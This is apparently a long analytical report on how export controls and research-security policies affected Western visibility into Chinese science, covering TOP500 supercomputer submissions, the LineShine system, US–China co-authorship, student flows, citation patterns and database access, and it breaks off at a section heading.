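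Linpack measures how fast a machine solves a large set of linear equations in which nearly every unknown appears in every equation. It uses 64-bit numbers, the high precision that simulations of weather or warheads typically need. Solving n equations takes about two-thirds of n³ arithmetic operations, and dividing that number by the running time gives the speed in operations a second, or flops. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, and an exaflop, the threshold for an "exascale" machine, is a thousand petaflops. The Chinese machine LineShine solved 37,647,359 equations, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026). The run would have taken about four and a half hours at the 2.198 exaflops it reached.

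A TOP500 entry normally gives the machine's site, maker, processor, number of cores, measured speed and theoretical peak, and often its power use. In the November 2022 list, Sunway TaihuLight, in the eastern Chinese city of Wuxi, had 10.6 million cores, reached 93 of a possible 125 petaflops and drew 15 megawatts (TOP500, 2022). Specialists can use such figures to work out how well the processors and the network between them perform. The figures are also hard to invent because they have to agree with one another. For instance, LineShine's core count implies 22,680 nodes, and multiplying that number by the speed of one node gives the peak its owners reported.

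Owners still decide how much to disclose. Two American machines in the top 100 of the same list are listed with only "Government" as their site. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) reports that most of the cloud companies that have built huge machines for AI do not compete for a place. A machine's absence therefore does not prove that its owner has a political motive.

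### The blacklistings of 2015, 2019 and 2021

Foreign suppliers once saw Chinese supercomputing up close. In the 1980s, imported machines had to be kept in glass rooms while foreign staff held the keys and vetted all the data, according to People's Daily Online's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026). The state newspaper tells the story to explain why China wanted its own machines. Suppliers later lost that kind of access but still knew what they had sold. Tianhe-2, which led the TOP500 from 2013 to 2015, got nearly all its speed from Intel processors.

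In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put four Chinese institutions on the Entity List: the National University of Defense Technology, which had built Tianhe-2, and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The department said it believed the university's machines were used in "nuclear explosive activities". Intel could no longer supply the parts for a planned upgrade, so the university designed and used its own accelerator chip.

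The department added five more bodies in June 2019, including Sugon, a leading manufacturer. In April 2021 it added three chip designers and the national centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, this time citing military modernisation and weapons programmes. The chip rules of October 2022 required a licence for a wide range of goods bound for any Chinese supercomputer above roughly 100 petaflops, whether or not its owner was on the list.

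### When the submissions stopped

Published accounts disagree about when China withdrew, and the supercomputer lists themselves show that the dates they give belong to different events. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) puts the withdrawal in 2017, Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* puts it around 2021, and Reuters puts it in 2023.

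| List | Chinese machines | Best-placed Chinese machine |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 219 | TaihuLight, 3rd |
| November 2020 | 212 | TaihuLight, 4th |
| June 2021 | 186 | TaihuLight, 4th |
| November 2021 | 173 | TaihuLight, 4th |
| November 2022 | 162 | TaihuLight, 7th |
| June 2023 | 134 | TaihuLight, 7th |
| November 2023 | 104 | TaihuLight, 11th |
| November 2024 | 62 or 63 | TaihuLight, 15th |
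| November 2026 | 18 | LineShine, 1st |

Before LineShine, a Chinese machine last held first place in 2017. China continued to submit machines after that, entering the upgraded Tianhe-2, renamed Tianhe-2A, in 2018 with 61 petaflops. For the next few years it may have had nothing faster to submit. Its plans were still public in June 2019, when The Star's *US retains its position as country with the fastest supercomputers* (2019) reported that centres in Qingdao, Tianjin and Shenzhen expected to have exascale machines in 2020, 2021 and 2022.

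In 2021 China began to leave some of its machines off the TOP500 list. That June, TOP500's *Fugaku Holds Top Spot, Exascale Remains Elusive* noted the falling number of Chinese systems on the list but found no "definitive proof" of the cause. Rumours of at least one Chinese exascale machine were already circulating. In November, TOP500's *Still waiting for Exascale* mentioned reports of several Chinese systems at exaflop level, none with a submitted result.

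Smaller Chinese machines kept appearing on the Top500 list until 2023, two years after China stopped disclosing its most powerful ones. TechSpot counted one new Chinese system in the June 2023 list, and DigiTimes reported none in November 2024. The 2021 change reduced visibility more, because the smaller machines revealed little.

The falling totals make the loss look larger than it was. A machine stays on the list until faster ones push it off, so a country that submits nothing new loses places every six months even if it withdraws nothing. The earlier totals were also inflated. According to ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023), the Chinese company Lenovo used to submit many clusters that resembled web-hosting equipment. In June 2021 the average Chinese entry ran at about 2.4 petaflops, compared with about 7 for the average American entry. China had 162 machines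 on the November 2022 list, but only TaihuLight and Tianhe-2A were in the top 100.

### What Chinese scientists said about the reason

The best direct testimony comes from an anonymous Chinese scientist involved in the work. *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*, a 2022 South China Morning Post report, quoted the scientist as saying that research institutions had "halted indefinitely" the supply of data to the TOP500 because of "trade frictions" with the United States. The science ministry did not reply to the newspaper. In the newspaper's other report, Zhou Yu, a geographer at Vassar College who studies China's technology industry, thought it unclear whether anyone had given a national order to stop, since some Chinese universities still sent in results.

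Dongarra's account became firmer over time. In June 2021 he only guessed that there might be "some kind of political thing going on", as quoted in insideHPC's *Fugaku Stays on Top of Top500 Supercomputer List* (2021). Two years later he suggested that a Chinese machine in first place might lead the United States to restrict technology further, according to Tom's Hardware's *China May Have Unmatched Supercomputer Abilities, Third Exascale Machine Apparently Online*. A 2026 Tom's Hardware article reported that he had been saying for years that Chinese researchers told him they were not permitted to submit, and that the purpose was to avoid American attention.

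These accounts agree, but they come from one unnamed scientist and one American who passed on private conversations. insideHPC called fear of further sanctions the "consensus theory", though much of that consensus may be people repeating Dongarra. If researchers needed permission, someone above the laboratories made the decision, and no document has emerged showing who that was or what reasons they gave.

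Military secrecy is another possible motive. The National University of Defense Technology belongs to the armed forces, and an exascale machine can simulate weapons. But the university had submitted Tianhe-2 and Tianhe-2A to the TOP500 list, so its military role had not stopped it from submitting machines before.

### What outsiders could still see

Chinese scientists kept competing for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for scientific work on supercomputers. Entrants have to describe their machine and report how fast their program ran. A Chinese team won the 2021 prize for simulating a quantum circuit on a new Sunway machine, which outsiders call OceanLight. The team reported 1.2 exaflops on about 41.9 million cores. Outsiders learned about Tianhe-3, in Tianjin, in the same way.

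A prize paper proved that the machine existed and that its programmers could make tens of millions of cores work on one problem. This is strong evidence of capability, and in one respect better evidence than a Linpack score, because the program did real science. But the 1.2 exaflops were in 32-bit arithmetic, which is easier than the 64-bit arithmetic used for TOP500 scores, so the results could not be compared. Teams also choose problems that suit their machines. Dongarra said in 2022 that specialists knew the machines existed and broadly how they performed, but that without Linpack results "their performance remains a mystery".

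Outsiders relied on estimates. David Kahaner, who runs the Asian Technology Information Program, put OceanLight at about 1.05 exaflops sustained and Tianhe-3 at 1.3, according to Data Center Dynamics. If he was right, China had the first exascale machine in 2021, a year before the American Frontier appeared on the Top500 list. Tianhe-3 would also have outranked Frontier in both November 2022, when Frontier scored 1.102 exaflops, and June 2024, when it scored 1.206. If his figure for Tianhe-3 was a fifth too high, Frontier would have been ahead both times. Outsiders therefore knew that the two countries were close but not which was ahead, though in 2023 Dongarra thought it was probably China.

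Specialists could not agree on how many machines there were. In 2023 Tom's Hardware reported that a third exascale machine, apparently made by Sugon, had come online at the Shenzhen centre. No prize paper described it, and specialists had assumed that Sugon's blacklisting ended the project, because the company lost access to the processors it had planned to use, which were based on a design from the American firm AMD.

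China also publishes its own ranking. The 2023 edition listed many machines that were not on the TOP500, and 21 of its top 50 dated from 2021 or later, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Publishes Its Own Top 100 Supercomputer List*. The top machine reached 487.94 petaflops on Linpack, more than five times TaihuLight's score, but the Chinese organisers gave neither its name nor its location. They included no exascale machine, although Chinese scientists had already published papers about two. The 2024 edition had no new systems.

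The Chinese ranking shows that China had at least three machines faster than TaihuLight that it had not submitted abroad, and that it built several during the years of apparent decline. It may have had more, and outsiders cannot check the anonymous entries. The omission of OceanLight and Tianhe-3 suggests a deliberate policy, because both Chinese readers and foreign specialists could see that they were missing.

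### LineShine

China unveiled LineShine on 27 April 2026, and it entered the TOP500 in first place on 23 June. The machine is at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, which has been on the Entity List since 2021. It reached 2.198 exaflops on the Linpack test, about 80% of its theoretical peak. That was a fifth more than the 1.809 exaflops of El Capitan, the American machine that had led since November 2024 and helps maintain the US nuclear stockpile. LineShine also came first on the HPCG test, with 22 petaflops to El Capitan's 17.41. HPCG is closer to ordinary scientific programs because it depends heavily on moving data.

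Most exascale machines get their speed from graphics processors, or GPUs, which do many simple calculations at once. American controls restrict these chips, and LineShine uses none. Its 304-core LX2 processors are general-purpose chips, or CPUs, with circuits for matrix arithmetic built into each core. The processor, network and operating system are Chinese, although the processor uses an instruction set from the British firm Arm. Dongarra dates the start of hardware development to 2023, after the October 2022 rules.

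LineShine's design is weaker at the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. A third test, HPL-MxP, lets a machine do most of its work in shorter, less precise numbers and then correct the answer to full accuracy. LineShine came fourth with 7.92 exaflops, less than half of El Capitan's 16.7 and barely ahead of Germany's JUPITER. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) attributes the result to the lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators. LineShine also drew 42 megawatts during the Linpack run, about 42% more than El Capitan.

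Dongarra inspected the machine and published a long technical report describing its memory, network and software, along with scientific programs that include a simulation of the whole Earth at one-kilometre resolution. But he writes that the exact processor model, its manufacturer and its fabrication process "are not stated". The consultancy Jon Peddie Research attributes the chip to Huawei. SMIC is the obvious candidate for the factory, since other suppliers of advanced chips are off limits, but Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has documented either company's role.

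The missing details are the ones an export control official would most want. The manufacturer's name would identify a target for new controls. The manufacturing process would show whether existing limits on chipmaking equipment are working, and whether China can make such processors cheaply or only with great waste. A machine with more than 45,000 of them must have required a sizeable production run somewhere.

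### Why China disclosed it

Dongarra's hosts in China told him that LineShine had received no government funding, so its designers felt free to submit it, according to World Trade Scanner's *China's LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival*. This fits his earlier account of a ban on submissions, if the ban covers only state-funded machines. But the claim is hard to accept at face value, because the machine stands in a national centre and its chief designer, Lu Yutong, directs both that centre and the one in Guangzhou, as Shenzhen Government Online (2026) reports. Perhaps the company that built it paid for the hardware, or perhaps "government" meant only the central government. Even so, a lack of public money would not explain why the designers wanted to submit it.

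Addison Snell, who heads the research firm Intersect360, told Reuters that the wish for recognition surprised him more than the machine's speed. Official coverage supports the idea that recognition was the goal. People's Daily Online presents LineShine as a self-reliant system built despite "severe technological blockades". Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California thinks that China hopes to persuade the world that export controls are useless, and that people will overlook the details. Dongarra concluded that China could match existing technology despite the controls, but he did not suggest that the submission was a political message.

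Pride cannot be the whole explanation, because China had the same motive in 2021. Japan's Fugaku was the leader then, at 442 petaflops. By Kahaner's estimate, OceanLight was more than twice as fast, and disclosing it would have let China claim the world's first exascale machine. China gave up that publicity, so either disclosure had less of a downside by 2026 or the rules had changed.

Tom's Hardware suggests that revealing a supercomputer became less risky for China, because a machine made entirely from Chinese parts gives Washington little to cut off. The reasoning is sound, but some risk remained. On the day of the announcement, Goodrich called CPUs a "loophole" and urged tighter controls on exporting them to China and making them for the Chinese market. Chinese scientists had reportedly feared this kind of reaction. Tighter controls would badly hurt LineShine's builders only if they relied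 on a foreign factory or foreign equipment, and they have not disclosed which factory they used.

### Did the controls cause the silence?

Blacklisting alone has not always stopped Chinese laboratories from disclosing their best machines. After the 2015 listings, China submitted TaihuLight in 2016 and Tianhe-2A in 2018, and both ranked near the top. LineShine's owner was on the Entity List when it submitted that machine.

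The timing in 2021 still points to the controls as a cause. The first supercomputer list from which China appeared to be withholding machines came out two months after the largest batch of export-control listings, and the limited testimony also supports this explanation. DigiTimes also links the later drop in ordinary entries to the blacklisting of the manufacturer Inspur in March 2023, although the count had already been falling for more than two years.

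More of the evidence fits the narrower claim that owners conceal a machine when publicity could cut off something they still need from abroad. Sugon had already lost its AMD-based processors because of a listing. In 2021 Chinese designers could still lose access to foreign chip factories, design software and manufacturing tools. The October 2022 rules took away much of that access regardless of what anyone disclosed, so owners had less reason to hide their machines. The LineShine team then published nearly everything except the names that would help Washington write further restrictions.

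OceanLight also runs on processors designed in China, yet its owners have never submitted it to the TOP500, even after 2022. Its chips may depend on a foreign supplier that nobody has identified. Or the alleged rule about government funding may be real and still apply, in which case LineShine was an exception and Chinese policy has hardly changed. The November 2026 list slightly favours the second explanation. LineShine kept first place, but TOP500 (2026) noted that "No other big system from China was reported". A Linpack result for OceanLight or Tianhe-3 would be good evidence that the policy had ended.

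American controls probably gave China a reason to hide its machines, but the Chinese side chose to stop sharing results and could resume at any time. No American rule prevented Dongarra from receiving them. The controls more directly reduced what suppliers knew. Intel could have told American officials roughly what was inside the original Tianhe-2, but no American company sold the processors in LineShine, and outside specialists are guessing at who made them.

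The silence also makes it harder for the US government to judge its own policy. The Shenzhen centre planned an exascale machine for 2022, and LineShine appeared in 2026. If the centre had nothing comparable in between, the controls may have helped delay the centre by four years, which is the kind of benefit their supporters hope for. If the machine reported in 2023 was real, the delay was much shorter.

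## Joint papers, students and citations: did scientific contact shrink where it matters?

Nobody controls scientific contact as tightly as the few officials who could stop China's supercomputer centres from submitting results. *Scientific Isolation* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 99,000 American researchers worked with Chinese colleagues in 2018, and 146,000 Chinese researchers worked with Americans. These people leave records when they publish, cite each other or change jobs, so economists can measure what happened after American investigators began scrutinising them. Contact between the two countries shrank, including in sensitive fields, but American scientists kept citing Chinese papers about as often as before, at least until 2019.

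### Shares and counts

The usual measure of contact is the international co-authorship share, the fraction of a country's papers with at least one author at an institution abroad. This share can fall while the number of joint papers grows, if total output grows faster. A country that goes from 25 joint papers out of 100 papers to 36 out of 200 has 44% more joint papers, but its share has dropped from 25% to 18%.

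The American share of China's international papers fell from 44.5% in 2017–2019 to 39.2% in 2019–2021, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Recent Trends in China's Collaborative Research with Developed Countries* (2026). The number of US–China papers rose slightly over the same periods, from 55,279 to 56,159. The American share fell because China's joint papers with other countries grew faster.

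### When US–China work peaked

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that has warned about university ties to the Chinese military, studied the fields that worry governments most. Its report, *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, draws on more than 7 million papers about 74 critical technologies, published between 2005 and 2024. Joint US–China work in these fields peaked in 2019 and then fell. Americans took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and slightly more than a quarter by the end of the period, though the United States was still China's largest partner.

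ASPI also calculated a "collaboration intensity", which allows for the growth of science in both countries:

intensity = joint papers ÷ √(US papers × Chinese papers)

If both countries double their output, or China alone quadruples its output, joint papers have to double for the intensity to stay the same. ASPI gives less weight to a paper that also has authors from other countries, since a paper by one American and one Chinese scientist probably involves closer contact than one by a large consortium. By this measure, US–China collaboration is gradually returning towards its 2005 level.

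Schwaag Serger and Martins (2023), in *An Age of Disentangled Research*, date the turn to about the same time. They found that the number of US–China papers began to stagnate and decline around 2018, with a steep drop in materials science. The slight rise reported by the Japanese agency does not really contradict this, because both of the agency's periods include 2019, and a fall that began that year would hardly show.

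In artificial intelligence the break seems to have come a little later. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI papers and found that international collaboration peaked in 2017–2021, with a "strategic bifurcation" from 2022. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links the fall in the share of machine-learning papers with international co-authors between 2020 and 2024 to a decline in US–China collaboration. It also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the number of US–China AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in 2021.

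ASPI concludes that research security policies are having an effect. The timing is consistent with this, but the pandemic began soon afterwards and stopped scientists everywhere from travelling. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) gives two reasons to think that politics also mattered. US–China papers began to decline in 2019, before the pandemic, and they fell more than China's papers with the European Union, whose scientists faced the same closed borders. A later study by the data company Clarivate, as summarised by Knowledgespeak, found that China's links with the EU had since strengthened and were on track to overtake its links with the United States.

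### What the 2018 investigations did

Economists have tried to isolate the effect of American policy by comparing scientists who were exposed to it with similar scientists who were not. If both groups followed the same trend before 2018 and then diverged, the gap between them estimates the policy's effect. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a pandemic or a general rise in the number of papers.

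In August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign funding, and the agency began investigating grant-holders. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) identified 35,140 senior American life scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. They compared this group with 78,086 who had published with other foreigners but not with anyone in China.

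After 2018 the scientists with Chinese co-authors published about 2% fewer biomedical papers than the comparison group, and citations to their papers fell by about 10%. The gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic. The data cannot show whether citations fell because the work got worse or because other scientists became reluctant to cite it.

The effect reached far beyond the people under investigation. By July 2021 NIH had disclosed cases involving 214 scientists, but Jia and colleagues found similar declines at universities with and without publicly known cases. Most of the 12 scientists they interviewed were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions, even where the rules allowed it, because a paperwork mistake could bring intense scrutiny. Several had lost access to laboratories and machines in China that their work required.

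This is probably the study's most useful evidence about what governments can see. The number of papers fell slightly, but the interviews suggest that some Americans lost all direct access to Chinese laboratories.

Aghion and colleagues studied the same period from the Chinese side. They compared 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American co-authors between 2008 and 2012 and had no European ones with 17,858 who had relied on European co-authors and had no American ones. They treated 2018 as the start of all the new American restrictions, including the NIH investigations and the Justice Department's China Initiative.

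The researchers who had relied on Americans published only about 1% fewer papers afterwards, but 9% fewer in top journals, and their citations fell by 6%. They found new co-authors elsewhere, but these were on average less accomplished. The losses were greatest among the most cited researchers and in fields where Americans dominate. Materials science, energy and chemical engineering were among the fields with the largest losses.

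These scientists mostly kept working with their long-standing American co-authors. Their chance of publishing with one in a given year rose by 1.5 percentage points, while their chance of publishing with a new or recent American co-author fell by 1.8 points, or about 7%. An American who has worked with a Shanghai group for ten years can still ask what it is doing. But fewer Americans are meeting the young Chinese scientists who will run the next important laboratories, so there will be fewer of these contacts as older scientists retire.

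The results also give some support to the argument that less contact slows China down. Aghion and colleagues estimate that Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 top-journal papers in 2021, instead of 60,000, if the collaborations had continued. The estimate is rough and covers all of science, not weapons research specifically. China's output of such papers kept rising, so the restrictions may have slowed its growth without reversing it.

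### Students who went elsewhere

American universities lost Chinese students as well. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used public CVs to follow 129,223 people who began doctorates in science and engineering between 2008 and 2019. It compared students with Chinese names to everyone else, before and after 2016, when anti-Chinese rhetoric and investigations began to increase.

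Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an American doctoral programme, a fall of about 15%. For students from the highest-ranked universities, the fall was 5.8 points. The proportion enrolling in China did not rise, so most of those who stayed away seem to have gone to other English-speaking countries. Flynn and colleagues estimate that the United States lost about 5,760 Chinese doctoral students between 2016 and 2019. Those who did go to the United States were about 4% less likely to take their first job there.

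The CVs come from a website that active researchers are more likely to use, so the sample over-represents them. This matters less for visibility than it might for other purposes, because active researchers have the most to tell. Students with Chinese names whose previous degree came from outside China also turned away from American programmes. They would have brought little knowledge of Chinese laboratories, so the United States lost talent but probably not much visibility.

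The wider student figures show a similar pattern. The US share of Chinese students abroad fell from about 48% in 2012 to about 28% in 2021, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency. Australia, Japan and South Korea became more popular. A student who goes to Australia instead of the United States may tell a supervisor there what they would have told an American one about a Chinese laboratory. The United States therefore loses more of this information than its allies do, but it could get some of it back through them.

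### Who stopped citing whom

Citations show whose work scientists are using. Flynn and colleagues examined the reference lists of 2.1 million papers that research teams in China published between 2011 and 2019. They compared references to American papers with references to British ones, to allow for China's growing reliance on its own science.

After 2016 the American share of Chinese reference lists fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to the British share, or about 6.5%. The fall was about 10% for references to papers less than about five years old. Chinese scientists cited even the very best American work less.

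Flynn and colleagues then measured citations of Chinese work in 2.8 million papers by American and British teams. They found no significant change in how often the American teams cited Chinese work relative to the British teams. Tension between the United States and China reduced the flow of published knowledge from the United States to China much more than the flow in the other direction.

Simon and Wagner expected Chinese scientists to keep learning from American journals while Americans lost their early notice of Chinese advances. Given this evidence, the first half of that prediction looks doubtful, at least for the years up to 2019. The second half may still be right, because citations appear only after a paper is public and don't measure early notice.

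Americans also do not appear to have been following Chinese science closely. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) found that Chinese scientists have a far stronger tendency to cite American research than Americans have to cite Chinese research. The American tendency was almost zero, so it could not have declined by much. Flynn and colleagues' data end in 2019, before most of the fall in joint papers and before the chip controls of 2022.

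### Wagner's test of sensitive fields

If research security rules work as governments intend, international collaboration should fall most in fields with military uses. *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner 2026), a draft paper for a conference in Manchester, tested this and found roughly the opposite.

She started from the theory that scientists look for the best partners in their field and care little about nationality, so extra paperwork and risk should end only the ties that matter least to them. She then took figures on China's publications from Scopus, a large commercial index of papers, and sorted the fields by how close they are to military use. She put computer science, engineering, materials science, chemical engineering and physics in the closest group, mainly because American export rules and security policy name them. The most distant group included medicine, nursing, dentistry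 and the social sciences.

China's international share fell in every field Wagner could analyse. Between 2018 and 2022 it fell by between 2.7 percentage points, in engineering, and 17.3, in psychology. Most of the sensitive fields lost between three and six points, and health-related fields such as nursing, dentistry and neuroscience lost between eight and 24. She concludes that governments made collaboration harder everywhere but failed to suppress it in the fields where they most wanted to.

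Her totals support the first part of her argument, that a falling share of joint papers need not mean withdrawal. China published about 604,000 papers in 2018, including 464,000 with no foreign author, and 1.31 million in 2025, including 1.08 million with none. Joint papers therefore grew by 64%, from about 140,000 to 230,000, while their share fell from 23% to 18%. The quality of purely Chinese work also improved. Its citation rate was 15% below the world average for its field and year in 2018 and had reached the average by 2024 or 2025.

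Some of the numbers in the draft are inconsistent. Wagner describes the growth from 604,000 to 1.31 million papers as 54%, but it is 117%. She probably divided the increase by the final total instead of the initial one. She also writes that international collaboration grew "at a very low rate", although her counts imply about 7% a year. The draft gives the number of subject categories as 27 in the abstract, up to 24 in the methods section and 20 in the results. These inconsistencies do not overturn the field pattern, but they are a reason to wait for a finished version before relying on the details.

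A more serious problem is that she has no comparison group, as she acknowledges, and she warns that the data cannot link any change to any policy. The differences between fields may have little to do with research security, because much of the pattern seems to be older. According to the Japan Science and Technology Agency, China's international share rose from 17.3% to 24.4% in materials science and from 23% to 30% in physics between 2009–2011 and 2019–2021. In clinical medicine it fell from 27.8% to 19% over the same period, most of which was before the 2018 investigations. Chinese hospitals and medical schools were producing far more research of their own, which would lower the share regardless of US policy.

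Wagner also counts all of China's foreign partners together, so a Chinese materials scientist who replaces a co-author in Illinois with one in Manchester does not change China's international share. Schwaag Serger and Martins found a steep drop in US–China papers in materials science, one of the fields that Wagner considers resilient. Jia and colleagues found that American scientists with Chinese co-authors lost more citations in fields where the two countries had worked together most. These findings are compatible with Wagner's if scientists in other countries took the Americans' place. Foreign scientists as a group may still know China's sensitive fields well, but the US government would have to get more of its information second-hand.

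Her categories are also too broad to reveal much about biotechnology. Work on dangerous viruses could fall under medicine, which she places in the group with the least military relevance.

### Did authors change their words?

Wagner then asked whether scientists had kept working on sensitive subjects but described them differently. She took computer science papers with at least one author at a Chinese institution, about 4,000 from 2014–2017 and 5,000 from 2019–2023. For comparison, she used computer science papers from around the world, 6,400 from the first period and 8,000 from the second. She counted how often certain words appeared per thousand words of titles and abstracts, and calculated the change between the two periods.

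| Term | Change, all computer science | Change, papers with a Chinese address |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | +382% | −51% |
| Surveillance | +17% | −45% |
| Cryptography | −6% | −63% |
| Authentication | −14% | −72% |
| Spoofing | −27% | −89% |
| Facial recognition | −53% | −100% |
| Face recognition | −32% | −31% |
| Adversarial | +114% | +435% |
| Drone | +147% | +629% |
| Agriculture | +289% | +1,580% |
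| Healthcare | +291% | +57% |

Use of several security terms fell much more in the Chinese papers than elsewhere, and use of words such as agriculture, education and sustainability rose much more. Wagner thinks this is consistent with authors presenting their work as further from subjects that attract suspicion. She calls the results preliminary and leaves open whether the research itself changed.

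The evidence for relabelling is weak. The military-related terms on her list increased by an average of 122% in the Chinese papers and 86% worldwide, so Chinese authors were using more of this vocabulary overall. Authors trying to avoid attention would be unlikely to write "drone" seven times as often. Two of the civilian words, "healthcare" and "medical", also rose less in the Chinese papers than elsewhere, which doesn't fit relabelling.

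Wagner writes that research on jamming, cryptography, authentication and spoofing rose or held steady worldwide while falling in China. Her table shows this only for jamming. Research on the other three also fell worldwide, though by much less than in China.

"Facial recognition" disappeared from the Chinese sample, but "face recognition", which means the same thing, declined at the same rate as in the rest of the world. If authors were hiding the subject, they would presumably have avoided both terms. Chance is a simpler explanation, because a few papers can cause large percentage changes in how often a rare word appears. A word that appeared five times in 4,000 abstracts and later three times in 5,000 would have become less than half as frequent, and a couple of papers could account for the difference. Wagner's table gives percentages without the number of times each word appeared.

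Her Chinese sample also includes papers by purely Chinese teams, which make up most of China's output. Those teams have little reason to worry about American grant officers. A better test would compare Chinese papers with and without American co-authors, since only teams with American members have much to gain from changing their wording. If the wording changed equally in both groups, American rules would be an unlikely cause.

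### What relabelling would hide

The question matters because many analysts find papers by keyword. ASPI, for example, uses its own search terms to decide which papers concern a critical technology. Suppose a Chinese team that used to write about "jamming" now writes about "reliable communication in noisy environments". A search for the old term would miss its new papers, and an analyst who trusted the search would report that the work had slowed or become secret. Relabelling could also make the decline in US–China collaboration look larger than it is, if joint teams are more careful about their language than other teams.

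The use of a word can fall for at least three reasons. They call for different responses, but an analyst can't tell them apart from a word count. If researchers have renamed the work, the analyst needs better search methods. If they have changed subject, there is nothing left to find. If the work has moved into classified laboratories, open literature is no longer enough.

Scientists do change subject under political pressure. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, compared 6,926 US-based scientists who had Chinese co-authors with 13,685 who had other foreign co-authors. After 2019, those with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal funding than the others and moved further from their earlier topics. Li and colleagues give the example of Gang Chen, the MIT engineer whose prosecution collapsed. He turned from semiconductors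 to fluid dynamics.

They measured the change of topic by comparing the journals cited in each scientist's new and old papers. Citations are harder to disguise than titles, because a team still working on radio jamming needs to cite other work on it. Applying the same measure to Wagner's Chinese papers would help show whether their authors changed their research or only their vocabulary. Analysts could also follow known authors and laboratories instead of words, though this works less well for people they don't already know about.

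The study also points to a loss of visibility when scientists change fields. An American who moves from semiconductors to fluid dynamics may keep all their Chinese contacts but will gradually become less able to judge those contacts' work. Some scientists left research altogether. By the end of 2021, 92% of the scientists with Chinese co-authors were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others.

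### What publication records leave out

Better searching would not reveal unpublished work. If scientists had moved their most sensitive projects into classified laboratories, Wagner's figures could be the same, because the remaining open work might still involve many foreigners. Papers also omit most know-how.

Partnerships that never formed are missing too. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), a survey of Chinese-American scientists, found that most felt the chilling effect of possible investigations. Some were considering giving up on federal grants, particularly in engineering and computer science. Aghion and colleagues cite another survey, of 1,949 researchers at leading American universities. Of the scientists who had recently done research involving China, 16% had ended or suspended a collaboration there early or unexpectedly, and most of those gave the China Initiative as a reason. Surveys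 can count abandoned projects, but not projects that would have started if two researchers had talked at a conference.

Publication data also lag behind collaboration. Wagner and Cai (2026), in *Network Evolution and National Interests*, point out that a collaboration may begin as much as five years before its papers appear in a database. Some papers from 2023 therefore come from collaborations that began before the investigations, and the full effect of the restrictions on new contacts may only be appearing now.

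### Reading papers and knowing people

Reading foreign research and having contact with foreign researchers are separate kinds of visibility, since a country can lose one and keep the other. From 2016 to 2019, the United States became less attractive to Chinese students and new co-authorships began to decline, but Americans cited Chinese papers at about the same rate. Citation counts alone would not have shown this loss of contact.

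Contact also seems to provide something that reading papers does not. Flynn and colleagues found that Chinese scientists who had mainly cited American work were about as productive after 2016 as those who had mainly cited British work. Aghion and colleagues found that Chinese scientists who had relied on American co-authors did worse, more in the quality of their papers than in the number. The studies cover different people and years, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that scientists can replace a source of papers more easily than a colleague. If American co-authors gave Chinese scientists something they could not get from journals, Chinese co-authors probably did the same for Americans.

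The two kinds of visibility still depend on each other. A colleague in the field can tell a reader which of a hundred similar papers to take seriously, and a scientist who has read nothing will learn little from a laboratory visit. Wagner and Cai argue that a country which connects otherwise separate groups of scientists hears about new work earlier and sees more of what others are doing. They measured how often the United States lay on the shortest chain of co-authorships between two other countries. This fell by about 80% between 2003 and 2024 because other countries had formed direct ties with each other. Most of the decline came before 2018, too early for research security rules to have caused it. The United States was therefore already hearing less through other countries when it began restricting its direct contacts with China.

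None of these researchers measured how much of what American scientists learned ever reached an official who needed it.

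## Chinese databases: what foreign analysts lost and what they found instead

Even without meeting Chinese scientists, foreign analysts can learn a great deal from Chinese databases, which hold theses, contracts and company records that seldom appear in international journals. In 2022 and 2023, China restricted foreign access to many of these databases. Much of the academic material was available again by April 2024, and analysts found other ways to get some of the rest. The restrictions came from China rather than from American rules on collaboration, though American research based on the databases may have been part of China's reason.

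### What the databases contain

The largest academic source is the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), which Tsinghua University founded in 1999. It carries more than 90% of China's academic journals, according to Semafor's *Western scholars are worried China just got harder to study*. In Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023), Hermann Aubié of the University of Turku called CNKI perhaps the only place to find articles by good scholars at obscure provincial institutions.

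Anyone who counts Chinese AI papers without CNKI will miss many that appear only in Chinese. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) therefore added CNKI to a collection of mainly English-language sources, according to CSET's *Counting AI Research*.

Theses often describe methods and data at greater length than articles do, and they can become important years later. Scientists in India relied on a 2013 Chinese master's thesis for a 2020 paper on the origins of COVID-19, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty*. Analysts also use patents and procurement notices, as well as company records, which help show who owns a supplier. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, used records from the corporate database Qichacha in a report on China's space capabilities.

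### From contract notices to conclusions

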